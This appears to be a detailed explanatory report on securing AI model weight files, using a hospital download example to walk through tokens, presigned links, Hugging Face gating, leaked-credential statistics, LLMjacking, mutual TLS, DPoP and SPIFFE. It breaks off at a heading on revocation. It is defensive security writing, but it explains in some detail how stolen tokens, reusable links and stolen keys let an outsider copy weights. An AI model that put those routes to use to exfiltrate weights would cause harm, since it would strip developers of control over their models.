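# Access to AI model files: certificates, hardware identity and weak access control

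## What a model file is and what happens when someone asks for it

A trained AI model is a set of files, the largest of which contain almost only numbers. Developers keep these files in their own data centres, place them with hosting companies, and ship smaller ones to phones. Anyone who obtains a complete set can run the model on other hardware without the developer's consent, and quite possibly without the developer's knowledge. Access control for model files means deciding who gets a copy. It takes nearly all its tools from ordinary computer security, such as passwords, digital certificates and keys locked inside chips, and its distinctive features come mostly from the nature of the files.

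### What is in the file

The numbers in a model file are the model's weights, or parameters. Training adjusts billions of them at a time, and afterwards they stay fixed. A language model answers a question by using the weights in a series of multiplications and additions, in an order set by its architecture. The wider term "model artefact" covers any file that contains a trained model or part of one, including weights, checkpoints (snapshots that a developer saves during training) and adapters (small add-ons that adjust a model for one customer or task). *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 120 studies on the security of hosted models, ranks weights and adapters as the provider's most valuable assets.

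A model file has a simple structure. PyTorch's *Safetensors* page describes one common format, which Hugging Face, a company that hosts models, designed to replace pickle. That older format could run hidden code on the computer of whoever opened the file. According to Docs.rs, a documentation site for programmers, the first 8 bytes of a Safetensors file give the length of the header. The header is plain text and lists each block of weights by name, with its number type, its dimensions and the positions where it starts and ends. The rest of the file is raw numbers. The sample entry in the documentation is a block of 1 by 16 by 256 numbers in a 2-byte type, which makes 4,096 numbers and 8,192 bytes. A large model has more blocks, and they are bigger. Nothing in the file executes, which protects the person who loads it but also means the file can't check who that person is.

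RAND (2024), an American research institute that studied how to protect weights, says a thief still needs two things after taking them. One is the computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word). The other is the architecture, which RAND thinks an attacker might infer from the structure of the weights. The Safetensors header makes this plausible because it lists the name and shape of every block. Training equivalent weights costs much more. RAND cites $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, not counting data and engineering.

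The owner also has no way to take a copy back. Changing a stolen password makes the old one useless, but training a new model does not stop the old weights from running on every machine that has them. RAND knows of at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly, and cites press reports about Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024. In RAND's view, guarding any particular copy of a model has no further value once the model is public.

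Still, weights are among the easier AI secrets to keep. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, compare them with know-how, which spreads through code, documents, conversations and people's heads. Weights are discrete files, and a developer can gather them on a few secured servers. (The two secrets overlap a little, because access to the weights can reveal some of the techniques behind them.)

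### A hospital orders a model

Suppose a hospital buys a 70-billion-parameter model from a developer to run on its own server, so that patient records stay in the building. Zhou and colleagues describe such private deployment as common in healthcare, finance and government. At 2 bytes per parameter, the model file is 140 GB. A 1-gigabit-per-second line carries 0.125 GB per second, so the transfer takes 1,120 seconds, or about 19 minutes.

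RAND considers size an advantage for the defender, because the weights of the largest models run to terabytes and big transfers are easier to monitor or prevent. One terabyte would take a little over two hours on the hospital's line. Size helps less here, because a legitimate delivery and a theft both move the same 140 GB from the same server at the same speed, and differ only in who receives it. RAND also observes that most uses of a model do not require free access to the full weights, so a developer can usually provide an interface that returns answers without releasing the file. The hospital is an exception, because the developer has to send it the whole file.

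The download has five steps: request, authentication, authorisation, release and an entry in the log.

A request starts with a message that names a file and claims to come from the hospital. The developer's system has no grounds yet for believing this claim, and if it is false, the request is forged. The hospital, in turn, may have reached an impostor's site and be about to hand over its password or accept a doctored model. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the US standards agency NIST's rules for logging people in to government services, requires the service to prove its identity to the user as well.

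Authentication checks who or what the requester is. NIST's *Glossary* defines it more narrowly, as proving possession and control of an authenticator, such as a password or key, that belongs with a particular account. Temoshok and colleagues add that a successful login gives reasonable assurance that today's requester is the same as the previous one. A thief with the hospital's password can therefore pass authentication without any part of the system malfunctioning. Authentication also sometimes rejects legitimate requesters. If the hospital lets its digital certificate expire, its real server cannot fetch an urgent update.

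Authorisation comes next and determines what an authenticated requester may do. The hospital bought one model. If the developer's rule lets any customer read anything in the store, the hospital can also download an unreleased checkpoint, or an adapter that the developer made for a rival hospital, even though authentication worked correctly. Authentication and authorisation are easy to confuse because so many websites appear to settle both at the login page. *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (Borchert, Howell and colleagues, 2025) describes 19 example systems, built with 24 technology companies, that follow a stricter principle. These systems evaluate requests continuously, and nobody is trusted automatically for being an insider.

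Then the developer's system releases the file. It may send the bytes directly, issue a temporary download link, or send an encrypted file and withhold the key until the receiving machine passes a check of its hardware and software (remote attestation). A link is usually a bearer credential, which works for anyone who has a copy, so the file may end up somewhere nobody approved. Release is also the only step that nobody can undo, and correcting a bad rule afterward affects only later downloads. However, the transfer takes 19 minutes, so a system that detects a problem at minute ten can still cut the connection, leaving the recipient with about half the weights, which will not run as the whole model did.

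Last, the system records who copied which file, when, and to which machine. This record can't undo a theft, but it may be the only evidence that a copy exists. As SecurityWeek pointed out, an advanced intruder can get in, take the weights and leave without altering the original file, so the owner won't find anything missing. Logging fails if the entry is missing, if it names a shared account, if the intruder can edit it, or if nobody reads it.

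A download policy applies only to requests for the model file, so it will not catch an administrator who has direct access to the developer's disks and copies the file from there.

### A password and a key that stays put

If the hospital's administrator types the download password into a setup script and a contractor copies the script, the contractor can do everything at the download service that the hospital can. The service cannot distinguish the copied password from the original because both are the same data.

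Suppose the hospital's server instead has a private key inside a security chip. When the server asks for the model, the developer's system replies with a nonce, a random number that it will use only once. The chip signs the nonce with the private key, and the developer's system checks the signature against the matching public key, which need not be secret. The private key never leaves the chip, so a contractor who copies the server's entire disk does not get it. Someone who records the whole exchange cannot reuse the signature, because the developer's system will send a different nonce next time.

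Identity binding ties permission to something only the requester holds, so copied data alone is not enough to use that permission. NIST uses a similar term, authenticator binding, for establishing that a particular authenticator is associated with a particular account. The two are different, since a password can be bound to an account in NIST's sense and still be easy to copy.

Temoshok and colleagues count a key as non-exportable only if protected hardware generates, stores and uses it, and the main processor can neither read the key nor reprogram the hardware to release it. They require such a key at the highest of their three assurance levels. Keys that synchronise between someone's phone and laptop don't qualify because they are designed to be copied between devices.

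Even with a good key, an attacker has several ways in. Someone must first register the key with the developer's system as the hospital's, and if an attacker manages to enrol a different key, the binding will protect the attacker's access instead. Temoshok and colleagues warn that attackers may trick users during this step, and they require a notice to the account holder, by a separate route, whenever someone adds an authenticator. Malware on the server cannot take the key out of the chip, but while it is there it may be able to have the chip sign things. One countermeasure is a button that the user must press at each login, but this does not suit a server that fetches updates overnight, when nobody is there to press it.

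An employee may also deliberately pass the model on. Temoshok and colleagues say their protections are meant for credential theft, not willful sharing, which technical controls can rarely detect or prevent. The employee does not even need to share the credential, because the 140 GB file is already on the hospital's disk. Binding the permission to download does not protect a file once it has been downloaded, unless the file is encrypted and its decryption key is also bound.

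### Person, program, machine

The requester, so far called "the hospital," could be the administrator, the program that downloads the file, or the server that runs the program. A system can identify any of these, but identifying one does not identify the others.

Verifying only the person, the machine or the program leaves the other two unchecked. An administrator may log in with a hardware security key from a laptop at home, which confirms the right person but puts a very expensive file on the wrong machine. The hospital's server can prove its identity with its chip, but that doesn't show whether its download program has been altered or whether the person giving the commands still works there. Identifying the program doesn't establish where it is running or who started it, because the same software can run on any suitable machine for anyone who starts it.

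AI agents, programs that take actions with little human supervision, have made this more pressing. In the NIST draft *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) propose a project to help access systems tell agents from humans, link each agent to the person it acts for, and log its actions under its own identity. The draft leaves open whether an agent's identity should depend on particular hardware. The project would start with agents inside the enterprise and leave external agents from untrusted sources for later, although a developer with many customers will have to deal with outside agents. NIST's project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists the project as soliciting comments.

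For the hospital, the developer would ideally check that an authorised person approved the download, that the expected program is making it, and that the file is going to the server named in the contract. If the developer can check only one of these well and is worried about stray copies, the server is probably the best one to check, because the file will be stored there.

### Copying a model and imitating it

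People also speak of "stealing" a model when someone imitates it through distillation, without taking the model file. Manufacturing Business Technology's *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies* reprints a definition of distillation as training a less capable model on the outputs of a larger one. The imitator sends questions to the larger model and trains their own model on the answers.

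In a joint advisory on distillation in September 2026, three US security agencies publicly accused DeepSeek, Alibaba and four other Chinese firms of extracting billions of tokens of text from American models over millions of exchanges (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). The agencies accept distillation as a legitimate research technique, but they object to the scale and to the use of proxies and resellers to get around regional limits and terms of use.

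This report is about the other problem, access to model files. A distiller still has to train a model, and the result is a different model that behaves somewhat like the original. How alike the two are is a matter of judgement. In Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said only that such models appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. Someone who copies the hospital's file has the same weights as the developer after 19 minutes and never needs to send the developer another query.

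The defences hardly overlap either. NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching for abnormal usage, subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, and sharing intelligence between companies. None of these measures stops a download, and even a flawless check on downloads would not stop a distiller, who never asks for the file. The two kinds of attack are not completely separate, since Zhou and colleagues also mention attacks that steal proprietary weights through the query interface, but those attackers still work from the model's responses.

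## Tokens, signed links and forged requests

A program that downloads a model usually identifies itself with a bearer credential. The most familiar is the API key, a long random string that a service issues to a customer and that the customer's programs send with every request. (An API, or application programming interface, is the set of requests a service accepts from other programs.) An access token works the same way but tends to have narrower rights or an expiry date, and one account can have dozens of them. Companies use the two terms loosely. With both, the service looks up the string to find the account and its permissions.

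These strings are popular because a script can send one with nobody present, and they work from any computer without special hardware. This also makes them just as easy for a thief to use.

### A gated model on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts public models that anyone can download, private models, and gated models, which people must request access to. According to Hugging Face's *Gated models*, the person logs in, agrees to share a username and email address, and provides any other details the model's author requests, such as an employer or country. By default the system then grants access immediately, so gating mostly records who requested the model. To turn people away, the author has to switch on manual approval. The author can also have a program make the decision, and Meta screened the first applicants for Llama 2 through its own website.

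Hugging Face grants access only to individuals, not to organisations. Suppose the hospital from the previous section wants a gated model. Its administrator can request access only in a browser, and the model's author approves her request. But the hospital's server has to fetch the file overnight using a script, which can't log in through a web page. The script instead sends a token that she created in her account settings.

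Hugging Face's *User access tokens* describes three types of token she can use. A read token gives access to every repository she can read, including her organisation's private ones. A write token also allows uploads and changes wherever she has permission to make them. A fine-grained token can limit access to a single model. Hugging Face recommends a separate token for each app or machine, so that cancelling one leaves the others working. For production systems, it recommends only fine-grained tokens. An organisation's administrators can refuse the broader types, but Hugging Face accepts every type by default.

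A gated model's author approves a named person, but Hugging Face suggests that one member of an organisation request access and then make a fine-grained token for the production system. It adds that such tokens "can be shared among your organization". The author's list of accepted users will then show one name, however many colleagues and machines use the token.

Members of the organisation that owns a gated model can normally access it without applying. Hugging Face has an option that makes them apply too, except for administrators and the repository's creator. The model's author can block an accepted user at any time, but this only stops further downloads.

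### From the token to the file

Sending 140 GB takes far more work than checking a token, so large hosts use separate systems for the two jobs. One system checks whether the download is allowed. If it is, the system gives the requester a signed link to fetch the file straight from storage. The Amazon Web Services guide *Establishing guardrails and monitoring for presigned URLs* (2025) gives this as a core reason for using such links. Without them, the first system would have to receive every byte from storage and send it on. Browsers can also use the links without extra code.

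To make a link, a service with permission to read the file writes the request in advance, specifying the file, the action and the expiry time. It signs these details with its secret key and adds the signature to the web address. When someone uses the link, the storage system checks the signature, the expiry time and whether the service that signed it still has permission to read the file. It does not check who sent the request, which is why AWS's *Download and upload objects with presigned URLs* describes the links as bearer tokens.

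Hugging Face's *Authentication and Authorization* adds another step. The download program sends the administrator's token to the main site and receives a temporary storage token that works for only one version of one repository. The program presents this second token to the storage service. Hugging Face's *Download Protocol* describes the next stage, in which the program receives a list of the file's pieces and short-lived signed links for fetching them. Each link covers exact ranges of bytes, and a request for any other byte fails. Hugging Face recommends requesting large files in batches of 10 GB, so the hospital's program would request 14 batches.

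How much a thief can read depends on which credential leaks. A signed link gives access to part of a file for a short time, and the storage token gives access to one version of one repository until it expires. The administrator's read token gives access to everything she can read until someone cancels it. Until then, the thief can exchange it for new storage tokens and new links, so the short lifetime of each link doesn't limit the thief's access.

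### Five minutes or seven days

AWS lets customers make links that last up to 7 days. When someone clicks the download button in its storage console, the link it creates lasts 5 minutes, according to AWS's *Appendix A*, so a 7-day link lasts 2,016 times as long.

The risk doesn't necessarily grow by the same factor. Links often leak through logs, because web servers and proxies routinely record the addresses people visit, including the signatures. AWS removes the signature from its own storage logs and advises customers to do the same. Suppose a thief reads a company's logs once a day. A 5-minute link will still work only if the thief looks during the right 5 of the day's 1,440 minutes, a chance of 1 in 288, while a 7-day link is certain to work. The longer link is therefore 288 times as likely to work for this thief, but a thief who watches the logs continuously is equally likely to succeed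 with either link.

The hospital can use a 5-minute link for a download that takes 19 minutes, because AWS checks the expiry time only when a request arrives. A download that starts in minute four can finish around minute 23. If the connection drops at minute ten, though, the hospital will need a new link to start again. A thief who starts a download before the link expires can also finish it.

The links are also reusable. Over the hospital's line, someone with a 7-day link could download the whole model 540 times in a row. AWS says that these links don't support single use and that a service that needs it must enforce it separately.

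Many links stop working before their expiry date, because a link stops working when the credential that signed it does. AWS says the temporary credentials on its rented servers typically last about six hours, so a link signed with them lasts no longer, even if its expiry date is later. A link can last the full 7 days only if it is signed with a long-lived key. Administrators can also reject any link more than, say, ten minutes old, or any request from outside a chosen network. To cancel one suspicious link, the owner has to disable the credential that signed it or remove that credential's permissions, and either step also breaks other links that depend on the same credential or permissions.

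### Why the server can't recognise a thief

When the hospital's token arrives, the server can check that it exists, has not been cancelled and covers the file. A stolen copy passes all three checks, as the contractor's copied password did.

The remaining evidence is circumstantial: the network address a request comes from, the time it arrives and the amount of data it asks for. It is suspicious if the hospital's token is suddenly used from another continent, but this also happens when a hospital moves its systems to a different cloud provider. Restricting a token to one network blocks requests from anywhere else, and is well worth doing for a server that never moves, but it doesn't stop a thief who is already inside that network.

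Hugging Face lets anyone who finds another person's token submit it for cancellation, even if they have no rights over the account. The token stops working immediately and the owner gets an email. The reply is the same whether or not the token was real, so a thief can't use the service to check which tokens work.

### Forged requests and the checks that stop them

Sending a stolen token is one way to forge a request, and a check that stops one kind of forgery may not stop another.

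| Forged request | What is false about it | Check that defeats it | Where the check falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed | An old, genuine request arrives again as if it were new | A nonce, which the server accepts only once | The server must keep track of the nonces it has issued or seen |
| Altered | Someone has changed a detail, such as the file name, since the sender wrote it | A signature over the request | Any detail outside the signature can still change |
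| Sent with a stolen credential | The sender is not the credential's owner | Proof of possession of a secret key | An intruder on the owner's machine may be able to use the key there |
| False claims about the client | The sender misstates its location, software or device | Signed evidence from a source that the server trusts | The evidence is only as reliable as its source |

A signed link can prevent tampering without preventing reuse. If the hospital's contractor edits a link so that it names a rival hospital's adapter, the signature no longer matches and the download fails. But the contractor can send the original link twice and both requests will succeed, because the link contains no single-use value.

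The signature in a signed link comes from the service that made the link, and it proves only that the service allowed this particular download. The person who sends the link doesn't sign anything, so the link doesn't prove that they hold a key.

For proof of possession, the hospital's server has to sign each request with a key that it keeps. The signature must also cover the nonce, because otherwise someone could attach a new nonce to an old signed request. Signing both the nonce and the details of the request with the hospital's key protects against replay, alteration and copied credentials. Established methods can add proof of possession to ordinary tokens, for instance by tying a token to a digital certificate so that the token fails without the certificate's private key.

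False claims about the client are harder to deal with, because a signature shows who made a statement, not whether it is true. The hospital's real server could sign a message falsely saying that it runs approved software. Some systems accept weak evidence. For example, Hugging Face lets model authors exclude users in the European Union from gated models, but it judges location by IP address, which gives the proxy's location for anyone behind a proxy. Stronger evidence about a machine has to come from its hardware.

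### How many credentials leak

In 2023, two security companies found leaked credentials at AI developers. Lasso Security searched GitHub (where programmers publish code) and Hugging Face for exposed Hugging Face tokens, and found more than 1,600 that worked. Some allowed changes to the models of large developers, including Meta. Wiz found a storage link that Microsoft's AI researchers had published so that people could download some image-recognition models. The link gave access to the entire 38-terabyte storage account, including backups of two employees' computers. It also allowed visitors to overwrite and delete files, and was set to expire in 2051.

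The largest regular count of leaked credentials is GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026). GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding such leaks, scans public commits (saved changes to code) on GitHub for strings that look like passwords, keys or certificates. It found 28.65 million new ones in 2025, up 34% from the year before. Of these, 1,275,105 were for AI services, up 81%.

Public commits grew by 43%, faster than the number of leaks, so the average commit contained slightly fewer secrets than in 2024. GitGuardian also added 105 detectors during the year, many of them for AI services, and can now identify keys that it might previously have classified as generic. Some of the 81% increase therefore reflects better detection, though GitGuardian doesn't estimate how much.

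A string that looks like a key may also be invalid. GitGuardian found 24,008 secrets in configuration files for MCP, a standard way to connect AI models to other software, and only 2,117 of them (8.8%) worked when it found them. But credentials that do work seem to keep working. In January 2026, GitGuardian retested credentials that it had confirmed as working in 2022, and more than 64% still worked. GitGuardian attributes this to owners' fear of breaking whatever depends on the old key, which seems plausible given how widely keys are copied. In data from an attack on 6,943 machines, it found each working secret in about eight places on the same machine.

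These totals don't measure how many model files were at risk. The AI figure includes 113,000 keys for DeepSeek, each of which lets its holder query DeepSeek's models but doesn't give access to their weights. It also includes keys for search tools and other services used alongside models. A Hugging Face token might give access to private weights or to nothing of value, depending on its owner and type.

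In its November 2025 *Exposure Report*, Wiz examined the Forbes AI 50, a list of prominent private AI companies, leaving out the few with no presence on GitHub. It searched the companies' main pages, old versions of code, deleted copies and employees' personal projects, and found verified leaks at 65% of the companies. At one company, which Wiz did not name, a Hugging Face token in a deleted copy gave access to about 1,000 private models. Other leaked keys belonging to the same company's employees exposed training data for many private models.

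The 65% is not the share of companies that exposed their models. Wiz's other examples were an ElevenLabs key for that company's own service and LangChain keys that could list the organisation's members. Wiz also doesn't report that anyone else used the token to download the 1,000 models. But that one token gave access to all of them, and almost half of Wiz's warnings to companies either didn't arrive or got no response.

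### Stolen answers and their resale

Many other exposures let outsiders use a model but don't show that they could copy it. Marr, in *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves*, reports a 2026 scan by the security company Intruder that included Ollama, a program for running models on one's own hardware. Intruder sent "Hello" to more than 5,000 Ollama servers that were reachable from the internet and listed a model. About 31% replied without requiring a credential. Some of the replies suggested medical or cloud-management uses. Of the models Intruder identified, 518 were well-known commercial ones, and an outsider using them would presumably be doing so at someone else's expense.

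The 31% applies only to Intruder's sample. Intruder chose its targets partly by looking for web addresses that began with "ai" or "llm", so it missed servers with less obvious names. Marr compares the result with a figure of 18% that Cisco published in September 2025 and concludes that the problem is growing. That may be right, but differences in how Intruder and Cisco found servers could explain some of the gap. Intruder also tested only whether the servers would respond to a prompt, and did not try to take any model files.

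Criminals look for such servers too. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) reports that a Symantec decoy posing as an unprotected AI service logged more than 127,000 outside requests. Most were searches for usable models, attempts to use stolen API keys or probes for exposed configuration files.

LLMjacking is security companies' term for using someone else's access to a language model and leaving them with the bill. *The Rise of LLMJacking* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, November 2026), written with Google's incident-response company Mandiant, described fraudulent bills of hundreds of thousands of dollars and underground markets for the stolen credentials. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reported that the charges sometimes passed $100,000 in a day. Victims included banks, retailers and transport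 companies in North America, South America and Asia Pacific.

The resellers can charge very little because they don't pay for the computing. Antipov (2026), in *Полмиллиона запросов за 8 часов* ("Half a million requests in 8 hours"), reports that hackers sold unlimited access for $60 while a victim received a bill for almost $1 million. The hackers would need more than 16,000 buyers at that price to cover such a bill.

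The buyers get answers from the model but not its weights, so the owner can end the theft by cancelling the stolen credential. The theft is also fairly easy to notice, because half a million requests in 8 hours is about 17 per second, which would stand out on most companies' accounts. By contrast, someone who uses a stolen token to copy a private model needs to download it only once.

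## Digital certificates for people, servers and programs

The hospital proves that it has a token by sending the token itself, which is why a stolen one works. With a private key, the hospital's server can prove that it has the key without sending it, and a digital certificate ties that key to the hospital's name. Websites have long used certificates to identify themselves to visitors, and a developer can also require them from customers who download its models.

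### Keys and signatures

A computer generates a private key and a public key together. The owner keeps the private key to make signatures and gives out the public key so that others can check them.

RSA, one of the oldest schemes still in use, can be shown with very small numbers. Multiplying the primes 3 and 11 gives 33. The public key is the pair 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. To sign the message "4", the hospital's server raises 4 to the 7th power, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. The developer's system raises 16 to the 3rd power, which gives 4,096, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, which matches the message, so the signature is valid.

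Anyone who can split 33 into 3 and 11 can work out the private key. Real keys often use 617-digit numbers, and RSA is secure only as long as nobody can split numbers that large. Newer schemes use different mathematics but give the two keys the same roles.

Real messages are much longer than "4", so the signer computes a hash, a short value that depends on every byte of the message, and signs the hash. SHA-256, a common method, turns a message of any length into 32 bytes. It should be infeasible to find a second message with the same hash, so a signature on the hash is as good as a signature on the message.

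### From a key to a name

A public key doesn't show who owns it. If an attacker sends the developer a public key and claims it belongs to the hospital, the attacker's signatures will pass the mathematical check against that key.

A certificate authority, an organisation that others trust to check identities, signs a certificate containing the hospital's name, its public key and the dates between which the certificate is valid. Authorities usually keep their most important key, the root key, offline. They use it to certify intermediate keys, which sign customers' certificates. The hospital's server sends its own certificate, followed by the intermediate's. The developer's system uses the intermediate's public key to check the hospital's certificate, and the root's public key to check the intermediate's.

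Anybody can create a root certificate and sign it themselves, so the developer must already have the root's public key from another source. *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026), the current standard for encrypted connections, therefore lets the sender leave the root certificate out of the chain.

The developer's system must also check the name, the dates and what the certificate permits. One field shows whether the holder may certify others, and software that ignored it would let the hospital issue a certificate in a rival hospital's name. In *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens*, Campbell, Bradley and colleagues list several such details and advise programmers to use an established library, because mistakes in these checks have caused vulnerabilities.

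The hospital can also do without an authority by signing its own certificate and registering it with the developer, whose system then accepts only that exact certificate. This suits a developer with a few large customers, but someone still has to check that the certificate came from the hospital.

People can also hold certificates, for example on a smart card. Certificates are less convenient for people using a browser than for servers and programs. Campbell and colleagues point out that browsers typically interrupt the user with a menu whenever a site asks for a certificate.

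### Mutual TLS, step by step

On an ordinary website, only the server has a certificate. Mutual TLS requires one from the client as well. Under Rescorla's specification, the hospital's server (the client) and the developer's download service connect as follows:

1. The hospital's server sends a fresh random number, a list of the encryption methods it supports and a temporary public key that it has made for this connection.
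2. The download service replies with its own random number and temporary public key. Each side combines its own temporary private key with the other's temporary public key, and both arrive at the same shared secret. They encrypt everything after this point.
3. The download service asks for the hospital's certificate and sends its own certificate chain. It signs a hash of all the messages so far, using the private key that matches its certificate, and adds a checksum that requires the shared secret.
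4. The hospital's server checks the chain, the name, the signature and the checksum, and disconnects if any of them is wrong.
5. The hospital's server sends its own certificate chain, a signature over the messages so far (including the developer's certificate) and its own checksum.
6. The download service makes the same checks on the hospital. Only then should it accept a request for the model.

With SHA-256, the hospital's server signs only 130 bytes: 64 spaces, a 33-character label, a zero byte and the 32-byte hash. The label includes the word "client" or "server", so nobody can pass off a signature made in one role as one made in the other.

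The developer can still configure certificate checks badly. A client with no suitable certificate sends an empty list, and Rescorla's TLS specification lets the service either disconnect or continue without identifying the client. A service that handles clients with and without certificates may need to continue, but its download program must then refuse to release the model to anyone without a certificate. The specification also lets the software that uses TLS decide which names to accept. If a service accepts any valid certificate from a large public authority, it hasn't checked whether the requester is allowed to have the model.

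### Why a recording doesn't help later

Someone who records the whole exchange can't reuse the hospital's messages the next day, because the signature covers the download service's random number and temporary key, and both will have changed.

The recording also contains the encrypted 140 GB model. An attacker who steals the hospital's private key a year later still can't decrypt it, because that key was used only for signatures. The encryption depended on the temporary keys, so the recording stays unreadable as long as both sides deleted them.

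An impostor posing as the developer can't log in to the real developer's service by forwarding the hospital's signature either. The signature covers the certificate the impostor showed, and the real service accepts only a signature that covers its own certificate. If the hospital had used a password, the impostor could have logged in with it.

Reconnections are a partial exception because, to save time, the download service can give the hospital's server a ticket and a matching secret key that let it reconnect without showing a certificate. Rescorla limits a ticket to seven days. If a developer issues one-hour certificates and accepts seven-day tickets, the ticket can outlast the certificate by almost a week. A service could also keep issuing new tickets, so a single certificate check might in principle support access indefinitely. Rescorla recommends limiting the total time a server can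 keep reconnecting this way, taking into account the certificate's lifetime and the chance that someone revokes it.

A client with a ticket can also send "early data", a request made before the service has contributed its random number. Rescorla warns that an attacker may be able to replay such a request on a new connection. The attacker couldn't read a model sent in reply, but the service might act on the request twice, which matters more for a request to delete a checkpoint. Early data saves a fraction of a second on a 19-minute transfer, so a download service has little reason to accept it.

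### Tokens that need a key

A developer might want to keep using tokens alongside certificates, because a token can include permissions, while a certificate mostly just names its holder. In OAuth, a widely used standard, one server issues tokens and another accepts them. Two additions to OAuth make a copied token useless by itself.

Campbell and colleagues' standard, RFC 8705, ties a token to a certificate. The hospital's server connects to the token service with mutual TLS, and the token service puts a hash of the hospital's certificate in the token. When the server later requests the model, again over mutual TLS, the download service hashes the certificate used for that connection and compares the result with the hash in the token. If they differ, it must reject the request. A contractor who copies the token can't connect as the hospital without the hospital's private key.

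The download service only has to confirm that the same key is in use. It doesn't need to check the certificate's chain, because the token service has already decided who gets a token. Replacing the certificate invalidates the token, so a server with one-hour certificates needs a new token at least every hour, which a program can request automatically.

In RFC 9449, *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, Fett, Campbell and colleagues put the signature on each request instead of on the connection. This helps when mutual TLS is impractical, as it is for a program that runs inside a web page, and can also help when a company's encrypted connections end at a separate machine in front of the download service. For mutual TLS, Campbell and colleagues don't specify how that machine should pass on the certificate's details, whereas a signed proof is part of the request.

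The client generates a key pair, and the token service ties the token to the public key. For every request, the client signs a proof that contains the type of request, the web address, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token. The download service checks the signature and these details, and confirms that the key is the one named in the token. It should accept each proof for only seconds or minutes, and it can store the identifiers to reject repeats. Fett and colleagues acknowledge that checking for repeats isn't always feasible when many servers use one address but don't share their records.

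The proof leaves out the body of the request, most of its headers and the part of the web address after the question mark. If the developer's service put the file's name in that last part, the same proof would also be valid for another file. Fett and colleagues rely on TLS to protect these parts in transit, and a developer can add more details to the signed text.

They also describe a bank employee who signs a supply of future-dated proofs on a work computer and uses them later on another machine. The other machine never has the key, yet its requests pass. To prevent this, the service can require each proof to include a recent value that it has chosen and that nobody could have predicted. (DPoP calls this value a nonce, although clients may reuse it for a while, and the unique identifier does the single-use job.)

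Anyone can generate a key pair, so a valid proof doesn't establish identity by itself. Someone has to authenticate the hospital before giving it a token.

### Certificates for programs

The hospital's administrator can install one certificate by hand and put the renewal date in her calendar, but a developer can't do that for thousands of programs, particularly if each certificate lasts an hour. SPIFFE is an open standard for naming programs and giving them certificates, and SPIRE is software that implements it. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes how a program gets its first certificate without anyone storing a password in the program.

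Suppose the developer has an export program that reads finished models from internal storage. An administrator registers the program with the SPIRE server, giving it a name and listing the conditions it must meet, such as which machines it runs on, which user account it runs under and which folder it runs from.

SPIRE checks the machine first. Each machine runs a small program called an agent, which has to prove where it is running. On a rented cloud machine, the agent presents an identity document from the cloud provider, and the SPIRE server checks it with the provider. Elsewhere, the agent can use a key in the machine's security chip or a single-use joining token. The SPIRE server then gives the agent its own certificate and a list of the programs that may run on that machine. The agent requests certificates for those programs in advance.

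When the export program starts, it requests its own identity from the agent. The agent looks up in the operating system which process sent the request, which account it runs under and which folder it runs from, then compares these details with the registered conditions. If they match, the agent gives the program a private key and a certificate, with which it can open mutual TLS connections to the storage system.

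SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference* gives default lifetimes of one hour for these certificates and 24 hours for the authority that signs them. SPIRE can also issue tokens, which last five minutes by default. SPIFFE advises using certificates where possible, because an attacker who intercepts a token can replay it.

Two organisations can link their SPIRE servers so that each recognises the other's programs. The hospital could then run its own certificate authority, and the developer's service would fetch the public keys it needs to check the hospital's certificates.

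Short certificate lifetimes make accurate clocks essential. SPIFFE's *The Bottom Turtle That Heals Itself* (2026) warns that a server whose clock is a day off will issue certificates that all other servers reject. The agent also depends on the operating system for its information, so an intruder with full control of a machine could presumably make one program pass for another, though only among the programs registered for that machine.

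### What a stolen key is worth

A server often keeps its private key in an ordinary file, and a thief who copies the file can impersonate the server until the certificate expires. CNCF TAG Security's *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* presents short-lived keys and certificates as the solution. How much they help depends on when the thief gets the key and how quickly the thief uses it.

If the theft is equally likely at any moment of the certificate's life, half of that life remains on average. The last column below shows how many times the thief could download the hospital's 140 GB model in that time, at 1,120 seconds per download over the hospital's line.

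| Certificate lifetime | Average time left after the theft | Complete downloads in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 45 days | 3,471 |
| 24 hours | 12 hours | 38 |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 1 |

Shortening a certificate's lifetime from 90 days to one hour cuts the average exposure by a factor of 2,160, but a thief needs to copy the model only once. If a one-hour certificate is stolen at a random moment, at least 1,120 seconds remain in 69% of cases, which is enough time to download the whole file. The true figure may be higher, because a download that has started can often continue after the certificate expires, as it can with a signed link. A developer can prevent this by cutting connections at expiry.

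Short certificate lifetimes protect much better than long ones against a slow thief. If someone finds the key in a day-old backup, a one-hour certificate will have expired, while a 90-day certificate will still be valid in 89 cases out of 90. This is probably common, because leaked keys often turn up in old code and backups.

These figures assume that each renewal comes with a new private key. If the hospital renews its certificate but keeps the old key, the thief's copy of the key works with the new certificate too. Renewing early also gives a thief more time on average. A program that replaces its one-hour certificate every 30 minutes always holds one with 30 to 60 minutes left, so a thief gets an average of 45 minutes, but the program has half an hour to recover if a renewal fails.

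A thief who has the hospital's key can pose as the hospital to the developer. Posing as the developer to the hospital would require the developer's key. Rescorla acknowledges that TLS itself offers no protection against a thief who uses a stolen key to impersonate its owner.

### Revocation

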